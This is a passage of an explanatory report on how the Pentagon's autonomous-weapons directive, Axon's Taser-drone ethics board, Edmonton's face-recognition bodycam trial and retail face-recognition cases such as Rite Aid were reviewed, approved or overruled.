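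In both reviews, the officials must check that the probability and consequences of failure have been minimized, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. Some risk can therefore remain, and the directive gives no number for an acceptable level. The hospital board could argue about a known share of wrong disconnections, but the officials must set an equivalent figure themselves for each weapon, and they may not set one.

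### The legal review of a weapon

US military lawyers review weapons before the armed forces acquire them, whether or not they are autonomous. The lawyers ask whether a specific rule prohibits that type of weapon, whether its intended use would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that troops could not direct it at a military target. The directive applies this duty to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to modifications of existing ones. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

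A weapon that is exempt from senior review still gets a legal review. For many weapons with some autonomy, the legal review may be the only stage where someone outside the engineering and purchasing offices can object on principle.

Autonomy makes it harder to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate. A soldier decides where to point a rifle, so a lawyer can assess the rifle without knowing much about where soldiers will use it. The hypothetical drone's ability to tell a rocket launcher from a crane truck depends on its software and its surroundings. It might rarely make mistakes in an empty desert but often make them in a busy port. The lawyer may then have to find the drone lawful only in certain places or conditions, which become limits on its use.

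The directive asks for two legal reviews of the weapons that go to senior officials, and the timing of test results helps to explain why. A preliminary review can identify an unlawful idea before anyone builds it, but few test results exist then. A review before fielding can consider more of them, such as how often the finished weapon confused trucks with launchers. The department's general counsel, its chief lawyer, takes part in both reviews.

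### Lawyers and testers have seats, ethics has principles

The officials receive support from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the group, which the 2023 revision created, as a way to facilitate senior reviews. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. The other seats go to representatives of:

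- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment and for research and engineering;
- the general counsel;
- the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer;
- the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic tests of weapons;
- the Joint Staff's directorates for strategy, for communications and cyber, and for force structure and resources;
- the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

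Lawyers therefore hold two of the seats and operational testers one. Security specialists can come from the Joint Staff's cyber directorate or the AI office. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so the group has no independent academics, representatives of civilians in war zones or other outsiders. The group advises the senior officials, who make the decisions.

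The weapon must be consistent with five AI principles that the department adopted in 2020. Under these principles, staff must use judgment and stay responsible for AI systems, take steps against unintended bias, and understand how the technology works. The systems must have well-defined uses and pass tests within them, and staff must be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The reviewers need not include an ethics adviser. The AI office comes closest to filling that role, because it helps turn the principles into requirements that engineers can test.

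Written principles apply to every programme, even when no adviser is invited to the meetings. But someone still has to notice when a particular design conflicts with them. In the Stanford review of research proposals, panellists often raised risks that the researchers had missed. A similar reviewer for the drone might ask whether farmers in the search area tow equipment that looks like a rocket launcher from above.

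The department's AI projects appear to follow its guidelines unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets in a 2021 memo based on earlier ethical principles. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

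Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. They also included tools for surveillance and planning, which may not fall under the directive. The tenets were guidance, whereas consistency with the principles is a condition for passing senior review. These caveats apply less to the staffing problem the GAO found. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO said the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

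### New reviews and waivers

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. If the Army adapted its drone to attack fuel trucks as well as rocket launchers, it would probably need the officials' approval again. A modification that makes a weapon autonomous also requires review, unless an exemption applies.

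Under the directive, a large enough change to a weapon's algorithms triggers a new review. This goes further than the 2022 version of Microsoft's internal standard, under which replacing an AI model did not by itself reopen an assessment. However, the directive does not define what counts as a substantial difference, and it requires engineers to be able to reprogram weapons quickly. A military service that updates a weapon's software every week has a strong incentive to treat each update as minor, even if fifty updates together produce a very different weapon.

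Smaller changes still lead to tests. After the initial operational tests, the services must check that new software has not weakened critical safety features and look for new behavior in the weapon. They must also monitor changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests. This monitoring is the main protection if the enemy changes tactics while the weapon stays the same, because the rule on new senior reviews applies to modified versions.

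In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the deputy secretary to give written reasons. (At the Department of Homeland Security, the chief AI officer may waive even the department's own prohibitions on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.)

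A waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks attached to them, but the services must still test weapons and obtain legal reviews, because those duties are in other parts of the directive. A drone sent to a war under a waiver should therefore still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but senior officials would not have jointly judged whether those documents, taken together, justify letting it choose its own targets.

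### What is known about its use

In 2019, more than six years after the original directive, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cite the statement in their 2023 analysis of the revised directive. The Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had gone through the process.

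At a briefing on 30 January 2023, civil society representatives asked whether any weapon had gone through the review since 2019. An unnamed official replied that the Defense Department was constantly discussing whether particular weapons should be reviewed, but would not comment on individual systems. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that no reports showed the US using offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the department had not directly denied using them. The number of reviews, refusals and waivers since 2019 is not public.

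There had been no reviews by 2019, which could mean that the directive worked. Programme managers may have kept a person in charge of selecting targets partly to avoid the burden of two rounds with senior officials. It is equally possible that the military had no weapon ready that needed the review, or that the exemptions covered everything it wanted to build. Whatever the reason, the process had no record of refusing a bad weapon or approving a good one when the department revised it.

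### A safeguard or a route to approval

Supporters of the directive see it as a safeguard. CSIS called the earlier version's review "incredibly rigorous", and the revised version added several constraints. Before development, officials must now check that a weapon will stay within a geographic area as well as a period of time, which Human Rights Watch welcomed. Critics said the military had first deployed early armed drones for surveillance and armed them later without a proper review. The directive's clearer rules on modifications could prevent a repeat of this.

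A clearer review process can also make approval easier. The Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on weapons, thought the revision was apparently meant to speed up work on autonomous weapons by clarifying that process. A flow chart in the directive now shows programme managers whether they need a senior review and who will conduct it. The department said the update would help it lead both in deploying new systems and in safety.

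Human Rights Watch also objected to several changes in wording, and an unnamed department official answered some of the objections at the January 2023 briefing. One objection concerned the definition of "unintended engagement", the main outcome the directive is meant to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects that operators had not intended to target, while the new one covers force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that the definition would no longer include damage to, for example, civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target. The official said the department had wanted to broaden the definition. The text partly supports this, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

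Another objection was that the revision had removed several references to "control", including one to unauthorised people taking control of a weapon. The official said this was for technical accuracy, since the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The directive still requires designs to account for unauthorised interference. But Human Rights Watch has the stronger case on the broader point, because "control" covers a person's physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to do so, and the revision relied on "judgment" without defining how much is appropriate.

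The new version also replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. The official attributed this to the department's style guide, which does rule out the word "shall". A change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" may matter more. The 2012 version was meant to ensure that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version requires tests that provide sufficient confidence of this. The newer wording describes more accurately what tests can prove, but it also gives officials more room to accept a doubtful result.

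The main disagreement is over whether to ban some autonomous weapons, and better wording would not resolve it. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on those that target people and on any that operate without meaningful human control. A review cannot impose such a ban, because its purpose is to decide which weapons the military may have. In 2023, more than 70 countries supported a new treaty, while the US argued for voluntary commitments. Governments have not agreed on an international definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

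People who believe a machine should never select a person to kill will object to an approval however careful the review was, while those who accept such weapons under some conditions will care more about whether the reviewers see good test data and can refuse. Human Rights Watch also asked for more transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which would help with the second concern. It noted that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border agencies.

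### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. In early December, the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, though the department may have issued an update internally.

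The memorandum could lead to stricter or looser rules. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and blames earlier administrations for too much bureaucracy. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for its lawful use. These provisions don't determine whether the three officials will keep their power to refuse a weapon.

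The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, block its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Just Security notes that the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed in February over using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers have less power to limit how the military uses their products, more depends on the Pentagon's own reviews.

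CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the memorandum, argues that the directive's definitions should explicitly cover software that selects targets and sends weapons to attack them. Officials now tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile, but a network could assign targets to hundreds of simple drones, none of which selects its own. In CSIS's view, that software already performs the function that defines an autonomous weapon, so reviewers should treat it as one.

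Even with the change, weapons that use targeting software could remain semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review, if a person confirms each target the software proposes. Someone who has a few seconds for each of several hundred targets may confirm them as mechanically as an office worker clicks through requests from a software agent. The directive requires controls that support informed decisions, but it sets no minimum time for making them.

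Just Security recommends keeping most of the directive and clarifying how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, which would help settle the case of the scattered tanks. It also proposes that the department decide how the rules apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders.

A new command may soon have many more weapons to submit for approval. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. The department wants Congress to give the command powers to buy equipment like those of a military service. If Congress does not act, the memo allows Hegseth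 to delegate his existing powers.

Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must test weapons, obtain legal reviews and request senior approval. If the new command develops weapons itself, the department will need to make clear that the command has the same duties. The requirement for senior approval would apply in any case, because the directive covers the whole department.

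### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

The department has already changed how it reviews weapons that stop hostile drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. The memo applies to systems that protect US bases, critical infrastructure and other sites at home.

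The memo speeds up the legal review, the weapons safety review and the security approval for connecting software to military networks, without amending Directive 3000.09. These are the main checks before deployment for systems that the directive exempts from approval by the three senior officials. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base can fall under the exemption for local defence, and a jammer can fall under the one for non-physical force.

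Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *United States: Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Department of War press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials may grant interim or conditional approval. The department wants to cut the time for security approvals from months to days or weeks for software that has already passed its tests.

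An official who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the department's counter-drone organisation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

There are good reasons for some of these rules. A hostile drone can threaten a base while lawyers wait for documents, and two services gain little from testing the same jammer in the same way. Written reasons also make it easier to find and correct a bad refusal. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law.

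The incentives still favour approval, because the published accounts describe a duty to explain each refusal but no such duty for approvals. A lawyer who doubts that a weapon can distinguish a hostile drone from a small civilian aircraft has about 10 days to work out why, and then has to defend the refusal to an organisation whose job is to get these weapons into use. The 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so much may depend on what counts as necessary. The deadline does little harm if the lawyer can insist on results from tests near a civilian airport, but if a description from the manufacturer is enough, the lawyer could have to decide quickly with little evidence.

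Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. It instructs officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The earlier version told the services to send completed legal reviews to a deputy general counsel for the department's priority weapons programmes. Under the corrected version, the reviews still go to the general counsel's office, but through the legal adviser of Task Force 401. Hegseth also removed a line saying that the deputy general counsel would help coordinate a review before fielding. The department did not immediately explain the changes.

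## Axon's Taser drone: an outside ethics board overruled

Senior Pentagon officials can refuse a weapon. At Axon, the US company that makes the Taser, outside experts reviewed the company's plans, but management was free to ignore their advice. In June 2022, management publicly went against that advice on a drone that would carry a Taser.

About 94% of US police agencies issue Tasers, which fire barbed probes that deliver an electric shock. Axon makes Tasers and is also the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It created its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products" (*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board*, 2019).

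### Members and promises

The members came from computer science, law, policing, civil liberties and public policy. By 2022 they included Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University; Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI; and Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition, a community group in Texas. Carmen Best, a former Seattle police chief, also joined at one point, according to Critical Communications Review's *Former Seattle police chief to join Axon's AI ethics board*. Axon picked the first members. After that, members suggested new ones and the board ratified them. In 2019 each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman directs, staffed the board and received $20,000 from Axon towards its costs.

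The board lacked some of the people it most wanted. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, more than 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups told the board in a letter that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities.

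Axon made the board six written promises, called operating principles. It would let the board discuss the pros and cons of any AI application or police technology it was considering that might carry substantial ethical risks. It would also consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. The other promises covered information about how Axon's algorithms worked, what data it trained them on, what inputs they used, how it protected privacy, and how outsiders could oversee the technology in use. Employees could take their concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson. These arrangements did not require Axon to follow the board's advice.

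For four years, Axon often followed the board's advice. When the board concluded in 2019 that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, Axon agreed not to develop it. It also withdrew a tool that collected data from social media. But board members had seen the company reject other advice, and they knew it could do so again.

### A year on a narrow pilot

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Policing Project and the nine board members who later resigned, is the main source for what followed. It is detailed, but the three members who stayed did not sign it.

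The board first narrowed the proposal to one use, in which police would send the drone towards an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. Several members thought that some other uses, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border, did not deserve further discussion. The Taser of the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually had to stand closer to hit reliably. By a rule of thumb in US policing, an average person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds, so an officer facing someone with a knife may fire a gun from further away instead. A drone could bring the Taser close while the officer stayed back.

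Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce force. Only three of the studies offered any evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used them in place of milder force, shootings did not fall, and total use of force rose by 10%, though it declined after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts where some carried Tasers, but the researchers had not randomly chosen who carried them. Officers in Las Vegas replaced some heavier force with Tasers, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. The drone's main benefit was therefore plausible but unproven, and better evidence would have required something like the pilot the board was debating.

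### The proposed safeguards

The board wrote the rules for a pilot before it voted on the pilot. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members were firm about these rules because they understood that Axon might go ahead against their advice.

| Safeguard | What the board wanted |
|---|---|
| No lethal or autonomous weapons | The drone never carries a firearm, and a person decides on each use of force. |
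| Safety thresholds | The weapon is accurate in different weather, resists hacking, and has controls against misfires and targeting errors. |
| Firing lock-out | The Taser stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing complies with law and policy. |
| Transparency portal | Agencies publish details and redacted video of each incident after a reasonable time. |
| Audit of aiming software | Independent auditors check any AI that helps to aim for racial and other bias, and the audit is public. |
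| Data collection | Axon gives researchers and the public anonymised data on performance and outcomes. |
| Markings | The drone visibly belongs to the police, and to a named agency. |
| Video | The drone records the whole incident, whether or not anyone fires. |
| Democratic authorisation | Lawmakers approve the use of the drone, and the agency adopts a policy that meets Axon's minimum standards. |
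| Closed list of uses | The agency's policy forbids every use that it does not expressly permit. |
| Rules on force | Officers first try to calm the situation, unless the suspect poses an imminent threat to others. |
| Investigation | A supervisor or independent body investigates each use and publishes a report. |
| Operator at the scene | The operator is present and, unless it would endanger officers, can see both drone and suspect before firing. |
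| Operational training | Operators learn to allow for wind, bad weather, obstacles and bystanders. |
| Policy training | Operators show that they know the rules on force and permitted uses. |
| De-escalation training | Operators learn to calm a confrontation through a drone or robot. |
| Customer vetting | Axon checks buyers thoroughly and limits the pilot to the US, the UK and the European Union. |
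| Clawback | Axon disables or takes back the technology if a customer misuses it. |

The ban on autonomy went further than requiring human supervision. It also barred operators from giving the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. The Pentagon can approve some weapons that work this way, but the board excluded them all. AI could still help with aiming, subject to the audit.

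The board left some safeguards unfinished. It set no figures for accuracy, said the right standard for using force from a distance needed more study, and did not settle how Axon would take a drone back. One idea was to sell the drone as a service, so that the company could switch it off. One member opposed requiring lawmakers' approval and thought an agency's internal policy would be enough.

Engineers could build several protections into the drone, including recording and the firing lock-out. But even the lock-out depended on a supervisor who might work alongside the officer asking to fire. The rules on permitted uses, de-escalation and investigation depended almost entirely on the police agency, and most of the disagreement in the final vote was about whether agencies would follow them.

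### Eight votes to four

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four that Axon should not run the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. Members on both sides regarded the problem as urgent. US police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, while the latest annual figures showed eleven police killings in Germany and three in England and Wales. (For some members, those low figures were a reason to decide separately for each country.)

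The four members in the minority believed the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many deaths the drone might prevent. Some of them gave particular weight to the requirement that lawmakers authorise each deployment.

The majority accepted that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards but doubted these would work in American policing as it was. A written policy protects people only if someone enforces it, and many agencies lacked rigorous oversight. Officers already misused ordinary Tasers despite specific rules, and had reportedly shocked young children and people in handcuffs. Officers also had little to fear from lawsuits, because a doctrine called qualified immunity blocks many claims and their employers almost always pay any damages.

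The board had designed the pilot for an ideal agency, but the country has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Vetting agencies would not be enough, because officers move between them. A study of Florida found that, in an average year, just under 1,100 officers working for agencies in the state had previously been fired from a police agency. Some board members also feared that expensive weapons would draw money away from other ways to save lives, such as sending someone other than the police to mental health crises.

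Distance also created a legal problem. The US Constitution requires police to use only reasonable force, and courts judge this partly from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, who may fear for his life. A remote operator faces no such danger, so rules that account for an officer's fear might permit the operator to use too much force. Research on military drones suggested that operators may also come to see the people on their screens as less human.

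Members disagreed about how Axon's example would affect its competitors. By moving first, Axon might set high standards for the industry, or it might open a market to companies that would sell similar drones without the safeguards and then pressure Axon to drop its own.

The disagreement depends largely on whether use of the drone would have stayed limited to a pilot. Choosing a few cities carefully could have kept it away from the worst agencies, which favours the minority. The majority was thinking of what would happen after a successful pilot, when Axon would want to sell the drone widely and the board could only advise against it. The board could set limits on the pilot's scope but could not enforce them, which was itself a reason to vote no.

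### Uvalde, the announcement and the resignations

Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone that could incapacitate a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds. The plan also included virtual reality training and a network of cameras, monitored by humans and AI, that first responders could use during an attack.

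*The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes Axon's proposal to install drones in school ceilings, inside cases that resembled smoke detectors. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot elsewhere would fly the drone to the attacker, give orders through a loudspeaker and fire up to four darts. If those failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with the drone.

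The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated that use or written safeguards for it. A remote pilot would have broken the rule that operators must be at the scene. Members pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless, and that a drone cannot open doors, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in them. Several members worried that schools would use the cameras for everyday discipline, with Black students four times as likely as others to attend a school with heavy surveillance.

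Axon told the board about the announcement shortly before making it. In an interview with the news site The Markup, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said of Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, "I begged Rick not to go public." Members regarded the announcement as a breach of Axon's promise to consult them. In the 2019 wording of the operating principles, Axon had promised a discussion while it was considering a risky technology. The wording did not mention announcements, and Axon was still far from launching a product, but a few days' notice of a decision already taken hardly meets that promise.

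Nine board members resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the board 13 members, and other accounts give 11 or 12. Friedman and colleagues use 12, which matches the number of votes cast. If 12 is correct, at least one of the nine had voted for the police pilot a few weeks earlier, and so could accept a Taser drone under strict conditions but not the way Axon went about building one.

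Smith announced a pause as the resignations became public. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

### Smith's case

Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the country needed something better than the same fruitless debate after every attack. He had already described school drones in a 2019 book. In an Associated Press interview published in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he said he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police at Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He wanted the public to discuss the drone as a possible solution, and he denied accusations that he was exploiting the shooting.

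He also regretted that members had resigned before Axon had heard or could answer their technical questions. He had a point, because the company made its announcement before the board had explained its vote. A short written summary on the day of the vote would have weakened this complaint, but he could also have waited for the explanation. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since the drone was a couple of years away even on Axon's best timeline. Announcing that development had formally begun also conflicted with opening a discussion about whether to begin it.

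Using a newspaper's database of fatal police shootings, Axon later estimated that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of cases. It also estimated that a better handheld Taser would have prevented around 40% of the shootings, and the two together up to 72%. By these figures, adding drones to better handheld Tasers would prevent about another 32% of fatal shootings, well below 57%. Axon did not explain its method when The Markup asked. The estimate covers police shootings, the use the board had studied, and is not evidence for using drones in schools.

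### What stopped the project

Axon's ethics board voted against a cautious version of the project, and within three weeks the company announced a much bolder one.

The pause came only after the resignations and several days of public criticism, and nobody outside Axon can tell how much each contributed. Smith credited the discussion that followed his announcement, but the resignations were a large part of that discussion and gave reporters a simple story about a company whose own ethics advisers had quit. Some shareholders objected too. One, a foundation, asked the others to vote to end the drone programme and complained that Smith had not sought meaningful input from the board.

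The pause was also partial, as within months Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to build support for armed drones. In April 2023 Axon described less-lethal weapons on robots as an early concept it wanted to explore, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and small ground vehicles for military and police use. Some of Sky-Hero's machines can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In September 2023 Axon told The Markup that it was still researching the Taser drone but had none for sale. The resignations and the publicity probably delayed the project, and they may have pushed Axon away from schools, since it now said interest was highest where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public.

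Other companies did not have to pause. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned autumn trials of its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida. The drones would swarm, crash into attackers and shoot irritants at them.

The former members did publish their safeguards and reasons, which other reviewers can use. They could do this partly because Smith had made the project public. Their non-disclosure agreements covered products in development but allowed comment on anything Axon had disclosed. Axon had agreed to a public report on ION, but if it had broken that agreement and kept the project secret, members who resigned might have had to stay silent about why. They also lost access to Axon's plans when they resigned, so they could use resignation as pressure only once.

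### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls it independent, but according to The Markup, one of the company's executive vice presidents led it. The Markup also found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the council had published neither reports nor operating principles. Axon has since released a report on the council's work in 2023.

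Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council reviews only a small number of early-stage products each year. The old board could not examine everything either, but Axon had promised to bring it any technology with substantial ethical risks. If Axon chooses which products the council sees, the most contentious ones may never reach it.

Axon's drone business has meanwhile grown. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, a US drone maker. The deal makes Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the US and Canada. According to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, more than 1,500 public safety customers use them. In a typical programme, the drone flies to an emergency before officers arrive and sends back video. EFF fears that Skydio's reach could help bring about armed police drones,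 though the programmes Axon has announced use these drones as cameras.

It is unclear what ethical review these drones received. When police in Howard County, Maryland, expanded their drone programme that month, Axon said that its council "guides" the design of its products but did not identify any review of the drones. Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) credits the council with "ongoing input and feedback". Neither statement shows whether the council examined a particular drone, what it recommended, or whether Axon agreed.

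### Face recognition returns to body cameras

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test Axon body cameras with face recognition, which compares faces on video with those on a watch list. Up to 50 officers took part, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, and police had flagged 6,341 people for the cameras to identify. An Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado put the full watch list at about 7,000.

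In 2019 the ethics board told Axon not to use face recognition on body cameras until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Only then would the board consider whether using it could ever be justified. By 2025 Axon might have argued that the technology had improved enough, but the board that was supposed to judge this no longer existed.

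The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the trial in September 2025 and raised no objection because it was only a proof of concept. Police also wrote a privacy impact assessment, but it reached Alberta's privacy commissioner on the afternoon they unveiled the trial, a day before officers began using the cameras, according to Edmonton Journal reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The commissioner's office warned that it might not finish its review before the trial ended.

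Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the commissioner's office said the trial lacked approval, while police said they only had to submit an assessment and did not need permission. A researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the police commission's chair disputed. The article does not mention any review by Axon's council.

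During the trial, officers in the street received no alerts, and colleagues with special training checked possible matches later, so a wrong match could not immediately lead to an arrest. Axon says it will apply stricter standards as the technology comes closer to live use. But the cameras searched for matches whenever officers were recording, so people who merely walked past could have their faces checked, much as they would in a full deployment.

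A critical fault stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks of testing. The police commission's chair expected a report from the force before any further use, but it had not appeared by April 2026.

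## Face recognition in shops: one chain sanctioned, another cleared

During the Edmonton trial, specialists checked possible matches later, away from the street. In a shop, staff get an alert while the customer is still inside, and a guard may walk up to her a minute later. Regulators in the United States, New Zealand and Australia have each examined a chain that used face recognition this way. The three chains had done very different amounts of checking beforehand.

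### From the camera to the guard

The process starts with a watchlist of photographs of people whom staff want to recognise if they come back. Software turns each photograph into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face. When a customer walks in, the software makes a template from the camera's picture of her and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison gives a match score, which measures how alike the two faces are. If a score reaches the threshold the company has chosen, the system alerts staff.

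Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, started its facial recognition trial with a match threshold of 90%. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, 1,208 of the trial's 1,742 alerts, or 69%, were confirmed matches. So a 90% threshold does not mean that 90% of alerts are correct. Blurred photographs resemble many faces, and few customers are on a watchlist, which raises the share of false alerts, as it did on the hospital's network. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

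The software scans, compares and alerts without anyone's approval, but it cannot search a customer's bag or order her to leave. Staff do those things. The most important constraints therefore apply to staff: whose face they may add to the watchlist, who must check an alert, and what they may do afterwards. (Mobile Fortify, an app for US immigration officers, also relies on face matching.)

### Rite Aid: no test before use

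Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company on 19 December 2023 and announced a settlement the same day. According to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the case was based on a general ban on unfair business practices and a 2010 order about data security.

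The FTC's main charge was that Rite Aid had skipped the work a review would normally require. The company had not assessed the software's accuracy or whether it made more mistakes with some groups of people, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023). It also had no validation studies and did not adequately train the employees who had to act on matches. Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where non-white residents were the largest group, so those residents bore more of the risk.

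The watchlist held tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, Progressive Grocer reported, citing the complaint. The system generated thousands of false matches and sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). A short trial in a few stores, with someone counting the false matches, would probably have exposed the problem.

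*Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) describes how employees who trusted the alerts followed customers around, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The FTC said the system falsely tagged women and people of colour in particular.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement that Supermarket News published, it said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The FTC said the company had used the system in hundreds of stores. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided which account was right.

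The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. To use a similar system later, the company would need a monitoring programme to address the risks to customers, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. As part of the programme, Rite Aid would have to assess in writing, before deployment and every year afterwards, how accurate the system is and whether its errors could harm some groups more than others. It would also have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

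The order thus requires a review before deployment, though Rite Aid would carry it out itself. The company will probably never have to, because it closed its last stores in October 2025.

### Foodstuffs: a trial at the regulator's request

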